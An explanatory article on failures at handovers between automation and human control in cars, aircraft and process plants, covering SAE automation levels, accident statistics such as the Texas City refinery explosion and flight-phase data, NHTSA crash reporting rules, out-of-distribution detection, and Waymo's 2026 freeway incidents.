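# Transitions in autonomous systems: failures at handovers between machine and human control and in shifts to abnormal conditions

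## What a transition is and the steps it consists of

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for long stretches without a person directing each action. Examples include motorway automation in cars, aircraft autopilots, process plant control systems, driverless taxis and software agents, nearly all of which still rely on people for part of the work. A transition occurs when a different party takes control, the system enters another operating mode, or conditions stop being normal. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long argued that these systems fail mainly at transitions.

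A car is driving itself along a motorway while the person behind the wheel reads on her phone. A road crew has closed the lane ahead with cones. The car's software can follow lane markings but not a row of cones cutting across them, so it sounds a chime and displays a message telling her to drive. She puts down her phone, looks at the road, checks the mirror and takes hold of the wheel. As she turns it, the automation switches off. The car sways a little, then settles, and she drives on past the roadworks. If she had been asleep, the car would have slowed to a stop.

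Conditions went from normal to abnormal when the car came up to the cones. The operating mode went from automated to manual driving, and control went from software to a person. These changes often happen almost together, as they did here, but they can also happen separately. A driver who turns on cruise control on an empty road changes the mode and gives away part of the control while conditions stay normal. An airliner's automation can change mode by its own internal logic while the autopilot keeps flying, as *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes. Fog can thicken past what a car's cameras can handle without the car responding. A failure that the system neither detects nor announces is called a silent failure.

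### Where normal conditions end, and who must respond

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, provides the most widely used vocabulary for driving automation. It gives the example of a system that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, on well-marked roads without construction. All the conditions must hold at once, so a closed lane puts the car outside its domain even in good weather.

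The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests. In another of the document's examples, a system that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It uses its map and the vehicle ahead to keep going until the lines return. The system calls for the driver only later, when the lines disappear for longer.

SAE International counts everything inside the operational design domain as routine operation if no relevant part has failed, including emergencies such as braking hard for a car that cuts in. But its document also describes a driverless vehicle that meets unannounced construction inside its domain and cannot find a way round. The vehicle is stuck, even though nothing has failed and it has not left its domain. Abnormal conditions are therefore those outside the domain, or inside it with a fault or event that the routine logic does not cover.

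SAE's levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because they differ in who must act when the system reaches its limit.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who must respond at the limit | What the person can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, all the time | The driver, immediately | No guaranteed warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The person, after a takeover request or an evident fault | A timely request, then at least several more seconds of automated driving |
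| 4, high automation | The system | The system | A safe stop even if nobody reacts |

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver supervises it throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving inside its domain. The person need not supervise, but must be able to respond to a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"), the signal to resume control. Level 3 differs from the other levels because it requires action from someone who has been allowed to stop watching. At Level 4 nobody in the vehicle has to do anything. If the system cannot continue, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Božović (2026) uses Waymo's cars as the current example of this level in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*.

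Some Level 3 cars can also stop by themselves, for instance when there is a clear hard shoulder beside them. They are still Level 3 because they are not guaranteed to be able to do this whenever the driver fails to take over. A Level 4 car may also chime before the motorway ends, but it has to deal with the situation even if its occupant sleeps through the chime.

Level 4 vehicles can get help without giving up control. In remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless vehicle advice or confirmation but does not steer it. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, the assistant might see through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The software drives the whole time, even as conditions become abnormal and then return to normal.

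Manufacturers assign the SAE levels according to what they intend the driver and the automation to do. SAE International states that a person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. In *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) instead describe what the driver and automation are actually doing. Their scheme records who steers, who controls speed, and how closely the driver monitors the road, on a scale from 0 (such as when asleep) to 1 (fully aware). A driver who looks from the road to a phone therefore changes state in this scheme, even without touching a control, while the SAE level stays the same. At the bottom of the scale, she is out of the loop, meaning that she is not controlling the process and has lost track of what it is doing.

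Regulators have begun to address that gap between the assigned role and the actual person. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China has published the final text of its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems. 新华网's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the standard is due to take effect on 1 July 2027 and requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver can take over. It also quotes Ji Xuehong, an automotive researcher, who interprets the standard as making drivers liable if they have not taken over within ten seconds of the request.

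### Who starts the transfer

Handover and takeover describe the same transfer of control, in which one party gives up control and the other assumes it. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that some authors treated the two words as synonyms, while others used "takeover" for the whole episode. They propose also calling the party that requests the transfer the initiator and the party that receives the request the receiver. At the roadworks, the car was the initiator and handed over control, and the person was the receiver and took over. If she had noticed the cones first and grabbed the wheel, she would have been the initiator but would still have taken over.

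The receiver of a request does not have to comply. The person may ignore the chime, and when a user asks a Level 4 system to switch off, SAE International allows the system to delay doing so.

Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, sort transfers by who initiates them and who is in control afterwards, which gives four types:

- the driver initiates and the driver ends up in control;
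- the driver initiates and the automation ends up in control;
- the automation initiates and the driver ends up in control;
- the automation initiates and the automation ends up in control, for example because the driver has had a heart attack.

Lu and de Winter argue that the risk of a transfer depends on whether the party receiving control is prepared. A party that initiates a transfer to take control itself is usually ready, but a party that is given control by the other may not be. A driver who switches the automation on has at least been watching the road, while one who receives control from the automation may not have watched it for some time. They suggest that most simulator experiments study this last type of transfer because it could lead to a serious accident.

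The argument is plausible, but there is a counterexample in Lu and colleagues' later paper, which divides driver-initiated transfers into optional and mandatory ones, for six types in all. One of the mandatory cases is a driver who discovers that the automation has failed without warning. Because she initiates the transfer and ends up in control, she counts under the scheme as one of the parties who are usually well prepared, but she is unprepared because she has only just learned of the problem. How much warning the person had seems a better guide to risk than who initiated the transfer.

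Transfers also differ in whether they are planned and whether they are announced. A transfer is planned if the system can foresee it, as when the motorway ends at a known place, and unplanned if a crash scene or a closed lane forces it. It is announced if a takeover request comes first, and unannounced otherwise. SAE International gives a burst tyre at Level 3 as an example of an unplanned and unannounced transfer. No request comes, but the person feels the car pull to one side and is supposed to respond.

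Under the document, she has to respond to evident faults of this sort but is not expected to notice ones that are not apparent. Because she is also allowed not to supervise, nobody is responsible for finding a failure that the system has not detected and that shows no outward sign. At Level 2, the driver has a duty to look for such failures, at least formally.

### The steps of a transition

The episode at the roadworks breaks down into six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

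1. Recognise. The system or a person notices that conditions have changed or are about to. In some of the simulator studies that Lu and de Winter reviewed, the automation missed an obstacle or a traffic sign, so that everything depended on the driver seeing it.
2. Alert. The system issues the takeover request and gets the person's attention. A badly chosen signal can make matters worse: one experiment in the same review found that a beep distracted drivers and harmed their driving.
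3. Rebuild understanding. The person works out where the other vehicles are, what the road does next and what the machine is doing. She may have her hands on the wheel and still not know that a lorry is alongside.
4. Transfer. Control passes, typically when the person steers or brakes hard enough to cross a threshold. Mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode will do, can leave nobody steering, because the driver thinks the automation still is.
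5. Stabilise. The new controller brings the machine's motion back to something steady. A driver who turns the wheel too sharply can set the car swinging from side to side.
6. Fall back. If nobody takes over, the system tries to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It may end up stationary in a lane where other traffic is still moving fast.

The steps overlap. While the person is rebuilding her understanding of the situation, the car is still driving and may already be slowing down. Falling back is an alternative to a successful takeover, not its last stage.

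Two intervals measure how the steps fit together. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the same request to the moment the system stops controlling or reaches the hazard. The names have caused trouble here as well. Maggi and colleagues point out that an influential 2013 paper used "take-over time" for the warning that drivers get, while a later ISO document uses it for the time drivers need. The ISO document also adds an intervention time, which is how long the driver needs to carry out a suitable manoeuvre once she has control. The margin that remains is then

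remaining time = time budget − (takeover time + intervention time).

A driver can therefore take the wheel well within the time budget and still not have enough road left to steer around the cones.

The formula also hides the third step. Most of the studies that Maggi and colleagues reviewed detect a takeover when steering or braking input exceeds a set threshold. The driver's attention may have returned to the road well before then, or hardly at all, and this measure can't distinguish between the two. A short takeover time is therefore weak evidence that the driver understood the situation.

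### The general claim

The University of Michigan's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019), the web page of a research project on shared control of steering, states the broad conclusion that human-factors researchers draw: "performance breakdowns tend to occur at transition points and in off-nominal [abnormal] conditions". It cites experience in aviation and other complex fields, and singles out changes between levels of automation, unexplained actions by the system, and transfers of control without adequate warning.

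Woods and Sarter had supplied much of the reasoning two decades earlier, in a report to NASA that drew on simulator studies, pilot surveys and incident reports. Their central concept is the automation surprise, in which an aircraft does something its crew did not expect. They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the crew has gaps in its understanding of the automation, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays. For instance, they might notice it when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, which could leave little time to recover.

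They also give a reason to expect trouble specifically in abnormal conditions, which they call the escalation principle. The more unusual and urgent a situation becomes, the more there is for people to monitor, work out and communicate. If the machine also needs attention, it tends to need it just when people have the least to spare. Bainbridge's 1983 argument that taking over is one of the main tasks automation leaves to people supports the same expectation.

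This evidence supports the claim only if "transition" covers more than handovers. In many automation surprises, the autopilot flies the aircraft throughout, but its mode changes. Woods and Sarter list "late or bumpy" transfers as one of several factors that help a minor event grow into an accident, along with fatigue, weak crew coordination and unusual flight circumstances. They add that most breakdowns between crew and automation have no significant consequences, because pilots' skill usually makes up for them.

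The claim can also be true merely by definition. If investigators call conditions abnormal because something went wrong in them, failures will always cluster in abnormal conditions. Judging conditions against an operational design domain that the manufacturer wrote down beforehand partly avoids this problem. Accident counts are also hard to interpret. A takeover lasts seconds and a drive can last hours, so even if only a small share of accidents happen at takeovers, the accident rate per minute could be very high during them. But that rate may be high only because people take over most often where the road is already dangerous.

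## Whether accidents concentrate at transitions

To turn a count of accidents into a rate, one has to divide it by the time spent in the situation where they happened. Suppose a plant runs for 100,000 hours and has 20 incidents. Start-ups take 5% of the hours and account for 50% of the incidents, which makes 10 incidents in 5,000 hours, or one every 500 hours. The other 10 fall in the remaining 95,000 hours, or one every 9,500. The hourly rate during start-up is therefore 19 times the rate at other times. In general, if a transition takes a share t of the time and accounts for a share p of the accidents, then

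rate ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)].

The ratio depends as much on t, the share of hours, as on p, the share of accidents. If start-ups took 10% of the hours, the ratio would be 9, and if they took 2%, it would be 49. Published accident statistics often include p but not t, so t has to be guessed.

### Start-ups and shutdowns in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants run for months in a steady state under automatic control. Starting one up changes its operating mode and transfers some control to people. Operators run many of the automatic systems manually during a start-up, according to a safety bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2005).

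The most quoted figure is that process safety incidents (fires, explosions and accidental chemical releases) happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. A CSB digest traces it to a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body, and from there to a 1992 insurance survey of large property losses. *Be Smart* (2020), a guide from CCPS's parent organisation, AIChE, for plants reopening after the Covid-19 restrictions, repeats the figure. The losses behind it are more than thirty years old.

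The "five times" figure is also hard to reconcile with the digest's statement that most incidents happen during start-up, which is a small part of a plant's life. If the figure is an hourly rate, start-ups would have to take up at least a sixth of the time to produce half the incidents. If they take up 5% of the time, they would produce only 21% of the incidents. Perhaps "five times more often" originally meant five times as many incidents in total, not per hour.

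The digest also cites a 2010 study for the figure that 50% of refinery incidents occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The study is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article in which two ExxonMobil engineers explain a method of reviewing hazards. Citing papers from 1998, they write that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in "transient operations" and has at least half its incidents then. This share is partly true by definition, because their definition of transient operations includes runaway reactions and even the loss of containment itself, so an accident that begins in steady running can still count as transient.

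*Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) extends the count from Duguid's 1998 papers. It draws on a database of about 1,000 major incidents and finds that the plant was not in normal operation in 45% of them. The share was 37% for 1940–1969, peaked at 50% in the 1970s and was 47% for 2000–2005. Duguid gives no operating hours.

Insurers count losses by cost, and *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) covers onshore oil, gas and petrochemical losses above US$50 million, using percentages from a 2016 analysis. Operational failures, rather than causes such as equipment failure, were the main cause of 57% of the losses, and 63% of those happened during transient operations. Operational failures during transient operations therefore account for about 36% of all the losses. Again, there is no figure for the hours spent in transient operations to compare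 with this share.

One count suggests a weaker concentration. CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) reports that of 38 major incidents CSB had investigated since 1998, three occurred during the start-up of continuous process equipment. That is 8%, and if start-ups took 5% of the time, the hourly rate would be only 1.6 times the normal one. But the three incidents killed 22 people, and the count leaves out start-ups of batch processes and maintenance after power cuts. With only three cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

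According to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the oil company Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations in 1996 and concluded that incidents were 10 times more likely during start-ups than during normal operation. This may be the most useful figure, because a company knows how long its units ran in each state and can calculate a rate without guessing. However, CSB doesn't report the hours or the number of incidents behind Amoco's conclusion.

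The evidence is thus good enough to show that the start-up rate is several times the normal one, but not to give a precise multiple. The 19 in the calculation above is only an illustration.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance, and the US Chemical Safety Board reconstructed what they did almost minute by minute.

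The unit contained a distillation tower 170 feet (52 m) tall. In steady running, liquid leaves such a tower about as fast as it enters and fills only the bottom few feet, so the level instrument covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. It could not measure levels above that span. The written procedure called for a level halfway up the span, but operators habitually went higher because the level tended to drop during start-up and a loss of flow could damage the furnace.

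The night shift filled the tower until the instrument read 99%, but the liquid was actually at 13 feet, four feet above the instrument's range. One high-level alarm sounded and stayed on throughout the next morning. A second, independent alarm failed to sound, and nobody noticed.

The night crew then paused the start-up, which the procedure did not provide for. The operator who had done the filling left about an hour before his shift ended, without marking off the completed steps. The logbook entry read: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ("ISOM" is the unit and "raff" the liquid.) The incoming operator got few details from the colleague he relieved, who had not done the filling. He took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were also full. His supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night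 shift. BP had no rule about what one shift had to tell the next.

People at a morning meeting had decided not to start the unit because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the crew. After confusion about where the products should go, the operator closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. At 9:51 the crew began pumping liquid into the tower. A faulty meter showed some flowing out, and the control screen did not compare inflow with outflow. At 10:47 the only supervisor who knew the unit left for a family emergency.

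| Time | Level shown to the operator | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The level reading fell while the tower filled. Once liquid covered the instrument completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the furnace heated the liquid. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked normal.

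At 12:42 he grew concerned that nothing was flowing out and began to open the valve. This helped cause the overflow, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the liquid coming in, and the contents expanded faster. At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top. Relief valves sent it to a vent stack with no flare to burn it off, and it shot out and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent equipment.

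The start-up did contribute. The instrument was suited only to steady running, people had to balance the flows by hand, and the job ran across a shift change. But BP's staff had already reported the faulty level instrument, and supervisors put off the repair because the schedule was too tight. The operators had probably been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had also departed from the written procedure, without a disaster on this scale. Listing the explosion under "start-up" in a database records when it happened, but gives little indication of how much each of these causes contributed.

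### Airliners by phase of flight

Aviation has better exposure data. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the distribution of the 31 fatal accidents from 2016 through 2025 across flight phases with the share of time each phase takes in a 1.5-hour flight.

| Phase | Fatal accidents | Share of fatal accidents | Share of flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked or taxiing | 2 | 6% | not included |
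| Take-off | 5 | 16% | 1% |
| Initial climb | 2 | 6% | 1% |
| Climb | 3 | 10% | 14% |
| Cruise | 3 | 10% | 57% |
| Descent | 1 | 3% | 11% |
| Initial approach | 0 | 0% | 12% |
| Final approach | 4 | 13% | 3% |
| Landing | 11 | 35% | 1% |

Excluding accidents on the ground before or after the flight, 22 of the 29 fatal accidents happened during take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing, which together take 6% of the flight time. By the formula above, the hourly rate of fatal accidents in these phases is about 49 times the rate in the rest of the flight. The rate for landing is around 200 times the rate for cruise, but this estimate is based on 11 landing accidents and 3 cruise accidents, and on a landing share of flight time rounded to 1%.

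The count covers commercial jets above 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes), except those built in China and the former Soviet Union. It leaves out hostile acts and accidents that investigators have not yet classified, such as Air India Flight 171, which crashed just after take-off in 2025. The assumed flight length is also shorter than the 2025 average of 2.4 hours, calculated from Boeing's totals of 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures. Longer flights include more cruising per landing, so the real contrast per hour is probably larger.

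Boeing's figures are strong evidence that accidents cluster at the start and end of a flight, but they provide little evidence on whether accidents cluster when control passes to people. Near the ground an aircraft has little height or time to recover, whoever is flying it. One of the fatal accidents of 2025 was a collision with an army helicopter on approach, and in another an engine came off the wing during take-off. Neither looks like a failed transfer of control. The loss of Air France 447 in 2009 did begin with a handover, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, but it would count as a cruise accident in a table like this one.

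### Hard conditions lead to both handovers and crashes

People take over most often where the road is already dangerous, so the accident rate after takeovers can be high even if taking over does no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a difficult stretch of road leads to a crash once in 100 times and an easy stretch once in 100,000 times, regardless of who has control. If the car hands over only on difficult stretches, the crash rate after handovers is 1,000 times the rate on easy stretches, even though handovers cause none of the difference. Handovers could also be preventing crashes that the software would have had. This selection problem affects all the ratios above.

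Operators often shut a plant down in an emergency because a fault has already appeared, so accidents during emergency shutdowns are weak evidence that the shutdown itself does harm. Operators usually plan start-ups, so a high accident rate during planned start-ups is better evidence that the transition does harm, although maintenance just beforehand may have introduced faults.

To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare the same difficult situation with and without a handover. In a driving simulator, they could send every participant towards the same coned-off lane, after randomly assigning each to one of three groups. The first group would take over from the automation, the second would drive by hand throughout, and the third would stay in a car that slows to a stop by itself. If the first group crashed more often than the second, the handover itself would add to the crash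 risk. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether handing over was safer than having the car stop.

Researchers cannot randomly assign hazards on real roads. The nearest substitute is to study planned handovers where nothing is wrong, such as those before a motorway exit. Researchers could compare drivers who have just taken over with drivers who were already driving manually and pass the same exit at the same hour and in the same weather. The road and weather could not then explain any extra crashes among those who had just taken over, though the two groups of drivers would still have to be similar.

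Partial evidence suggests that difficult conditions are not the only cause of accidents at transitions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, analysed crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. For 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible before impact, and in 59 of these (54%) it was five seconds or more. In a set of 135 crashes, 82% of the drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had time to react to many of these hazards. But because the analysis includes only crashes, it cannot show how often drivers using Autopilot did react in time, or how often people driving by hand would have missed the same hazards.

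### What the reporting rules count

Regulators and manufacturers count a crash if the automation was on at any time within a set number of seconds before impact. If they counted only crashes with the automation still on, they would leave out cases where a driver takes over and crashes, say, eight seconds later.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with Level 2 systems or higher automation if the system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. At 110 km/h a car covers about 900 metres in that time. NHTSA also counts a system as engaged if the driver tried and failed to switch it on in that period, so failed transfers to the machine are included. Tesla's own safety statistics use five seconds, or about 150 metres at the same speed. A crash 15 seconds after a driver takes over from Autopilot is therefore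 reportable to NHTSA if it is serious enough, but Tesla counts it as a crash without Autopilot. This lowers Tesla's crash rate with Autopilot and raises the rate without it, which Tesla uses for comparison. Crashes between 5 and 30 seconds after a takeover also matter most for determining whether people drive badly just after taking over.

Both windows include the crashes that have attracted the most suspicion. When NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot investigation in June 2022, it reported on 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact. Under a five-second rule these still count as Autopilot crashes, although some commentators inferred that the system switched itself off so that Tesla could blame the driver. The timing does not show why Autopilot switched off, since a driver's last-moment braking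 also disengages it. It does show that there was no usable handover, because the crash was all but certain before anyone could have responded.

A wide window has a cost, because it also catches crashes that have nothing to do with the automation. A driver may switch the system off to leave the motorway and be hit from behind 25 seconds later. The order has other limits for anyone who wants to test the general claim:

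- It calls for reports of crashes and not of miles driven, so it yields no rates.
- For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle needs towing, and those with more than $1,000 of property damage. For Level 2 these are not enough by themselves, and the two sets of counts are not comparable.
- Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, which is what a reader would need in order to tell normal from abnormal conditions.

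NHTSA also found that, under earlier versions of the order, companies had misreported some Level 2 systems as fully automated driving systems and some fully automated driving systems as Level 2.

California's disengagement reports count handovers rather than crashes, but they are an unreliable substitute for the missing exposure figures. From the mid-2010s, companies testing automated cars in the state reported each year how far the cars had driven and how often the automation switched off because of a failure or because safety required the test driver to take over. Journalists and companies often used these figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover, and each chose its own roads. A cautious test driver who stepped in early made the software look worse than one who waited.

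The reports also cannot serve as the denominator for a crash rate at handovers, because they left out routine switch-offs, such as a driver taking the wheel at the end of a test run. The comparison needs these handovers, which happen in easy conditions. Test drivers are also trained, and their job is to watch the road, so their takeovers are a poor guide to what happens when a car hands control to an owner who has been reading.

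## Recognising that conditions are no longer normal

A car must detect abnormal conditions before it can respond to them by calling for its driver, slowing down or stopping. Engineers use several kinds of check, from simple rules to statistical tests on neural networks. Each kind misses some changes that another might catch, and all can raise false alarms.

### Rules, self-tests and comparisons between sensors

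The simplest check compares the car's circumstances with its written operational design domain. For a motorway system, the rule might be

inside the domain = on a mapped motorway AND rain below the limit AND speed below the limit AND no known roadworks.

The software checks the conditions continually, and if any of them is false, the car has left its domain. It can also predict some exits. If the map shows the motorway ending in 2 km, a car travelling at 110 km/h has about 65 seconds to get the driver ready. Designers usually set a stricter limit for switching the automation on than for keeping it on, so that it does not switch on and off repeatedly when, for example, rainfall stays close to the limit.

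Rule checks depend on someone having foreseen the condition and supplied the data. A map shows roadworks only if someone has entered them, and even then the entry may be wrong because the crew started early or closed a different lane than planned.

Self-tests check the equipment. The software can look for a patch of the camera image that never changes, which suggests dirt on the lens. It can also check that each sensor's messages arrive on time and that the values are physically possible. A sensor can pass all these tests and still give a wrong reading. The level reading at Texas City would have passed a range check, because 8 feet was a possible level.

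Comparing redundant channels can catch some of these errors. If two speed sensors read 102 and 64 km/h, at least one is wrong, but the software can't determine which. With a third sensor reading 101, it can discard the 64. The method fails when the channels share a weakness. If two channels each miss 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, both miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. If a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, both miss about 11 in 10,000.

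### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Much of the perception software in an automated car consists of neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. A network that classifies objects typically gives each category a score, such as 0.90 for "car", 0.07 for "van" and 0.03 for "cyclist". Engineers can treat a low highest score as a sign of uncertainty. They can also train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ, since the answers tend to differ more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

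The network's scores for the categories add up to 1 even when none of the categories fits. A network trained on data with no horse-drawn carriages may therefore give one a score of 0.90 for "van". Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such cases. The training inputs are treated as samples from a probability distribution, and the detector has to decide whether a new input came from that distribution. Deciding whether the car is inside its operational design domain is a separate task. Heavy rain may be outside the domain even though the training data contain plenty of it, and a carriage may appear on a road inside the domain.

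Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, use the network's own top number, which gives the score

s(x) = 1 − (largest category number for input x).

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead measure how far an input lies from the training examples. The network converts an image into a list of features z. For each category k, the engineers calculate the average features μₖ, and they use one matrix Σ to describe how features vary within categories. The score is the distance to the nearest category:

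s(x) = minimum over k of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations between the image's value and the nearest category's average. If the feature averages 10 for vans, with a standard deviation of 2, and vans are the nearest category, an image with a value of 18 is four standard deviations away and scores 16. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which engineers can choose by running the detector on ordinary drives.

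Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on ordinary photographs. With a standard network, the Hendrycks and Gimpel score reached about 0.76 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training categories and 0.85 when they were very different. Better methods reached about 0.96 on the very different images but only about 0.8 on the similar ones. Roadworks are probably among the harder cases, because the asphalt, lorries and cones are all familiar and only their arrangement is unusual.

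Results in robotics are similar. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to predict when a robot arm would fail at its task, using the internal features of the networks that control such arms. On tasks outside the detector's training data, its AUROC was roughly 0.7 to 0.85, depending on the network and the test. The detector had learned from both failed and successful attempts, an advantage over methods that learn only from normal examples.

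### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose that a car reaches a real boundary of its domain once in 1,000 hours and the software checks once a minute. The detector catches 99% of real events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks. In 1,000 hours it makes 60,000 checks, which yield about 60 false alarms and 0.99 true ones. The probability that a given alarm is genuine is

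0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 60) ≈ 1.6%.

A driver who gets 60 false alarms for each true one will probably stop taking them seriously.

The detectors in the previous section are also much less accurate than this one. If the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 that catches 99% of abnormal inputs also flags about 70% of normal ones. Catching 99% of abnormal inputs while flagging only 0.1% of normal ones would require an AUROC of about 0.9999.

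One remedy is to respond only after two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 60 to 0.06 per 1,000 hours, and the detector would still catch 98% of the events that lasted long enough. But errors tend to persist. For example, a low sun can shine into the camera for many minutes. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response, and a car at 110 km/h covers 1.8 km in the minute between checks. Real systems check far more often, which shortens the delay but gives them more chances to be wrong.

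Another remedy is to match the response to the probability that the alarm is genuine. If p is that probability, the car should respond when

p × (cost of ignoring a real event) > (1 − p) × (cost of responding needlessly).

If ignoring a real event does 1,000 times as much harm as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down whenever the chance that the event is real is above 0.1%, so an alarm with a 1.6% chance of being real is enough. If a needless stop in a fast lane does a tenth as much harm as ignoring a real event, the car should stop only when that chance is above 9%. Stopping too readily can also block roads, as Waymo's cars did during a blackout in San Francisco.

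### Faults that a controller hides

Some faults grow slowly while the automation compensates for them. Imagine a car with a tyre that is losing air, so that the car pulls to the right. The lane-keeping controller steers a little to the left to cancel the pull. If d is the pull and u is the correction, the controller adjusts u until

u + d = 0,

and the car stays in the middle of its lane. An alarm that monitors only lane position has nothing to detect.

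Suppose a fault pulls a car to one side, and the steering needed to counter it grows by 0.1 degrees per minute. If the controller can correct by at most 3 degrees, the car will hold its lane for half an hour and then begin to drift, with the correction already at its limit. The driver probably won't have noticed the fault by then, because people who only supervise a system often miss failures that trigger no warning.

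In 1985, one of the four engines on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot countered the uneven thrust by turning the control wheel left as far as it could. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

Engineers can expose such faults by monitoring the correction as well as the result. In the car, a value of u that kept rising on a straight road would have given nearly half an hour's warning. But crosswinds and sloping roads also require correction, so the alarm has to allow for them. Too low a threshold again produces false alarms.

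### When it is unclear which situation holds

A car's situation can be ambiguous even when all its sensors are working and every object is familiar. For example, a line of cones has an open side and a closed side, but both may be empty asphalt. Similarly, software agents sometimes cannot tell a test environment from a real system.

Police traffic breaks are one example of abnormal conditions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes how one or more patrol cars enter the freeway with lights on and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while a crew clears debris further on. There is no sign to tell drivers what is happening. Hogan was confused on first meeting a traffic break, but still slowed down and stayed behind the police.

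A driver can decide whether to pass a patrol car or wait without knowing what the police are doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software assigns a 70% probability to the patrol car merely moving slowly and 30% to a roadblock. If passing a roadblock does 100 units of harm and waiting needlessly does 1, the expected harm is 30 for passing and 0.7 for waiting. The car should therefore wait, even though a roadblock is the less likely explanation.

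On 6 November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past.

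### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo had been having trouble on freeways since the spring. It had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company described the first problems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the San Francisco cars, who noticed the car behaving oddly as it neared a merge.

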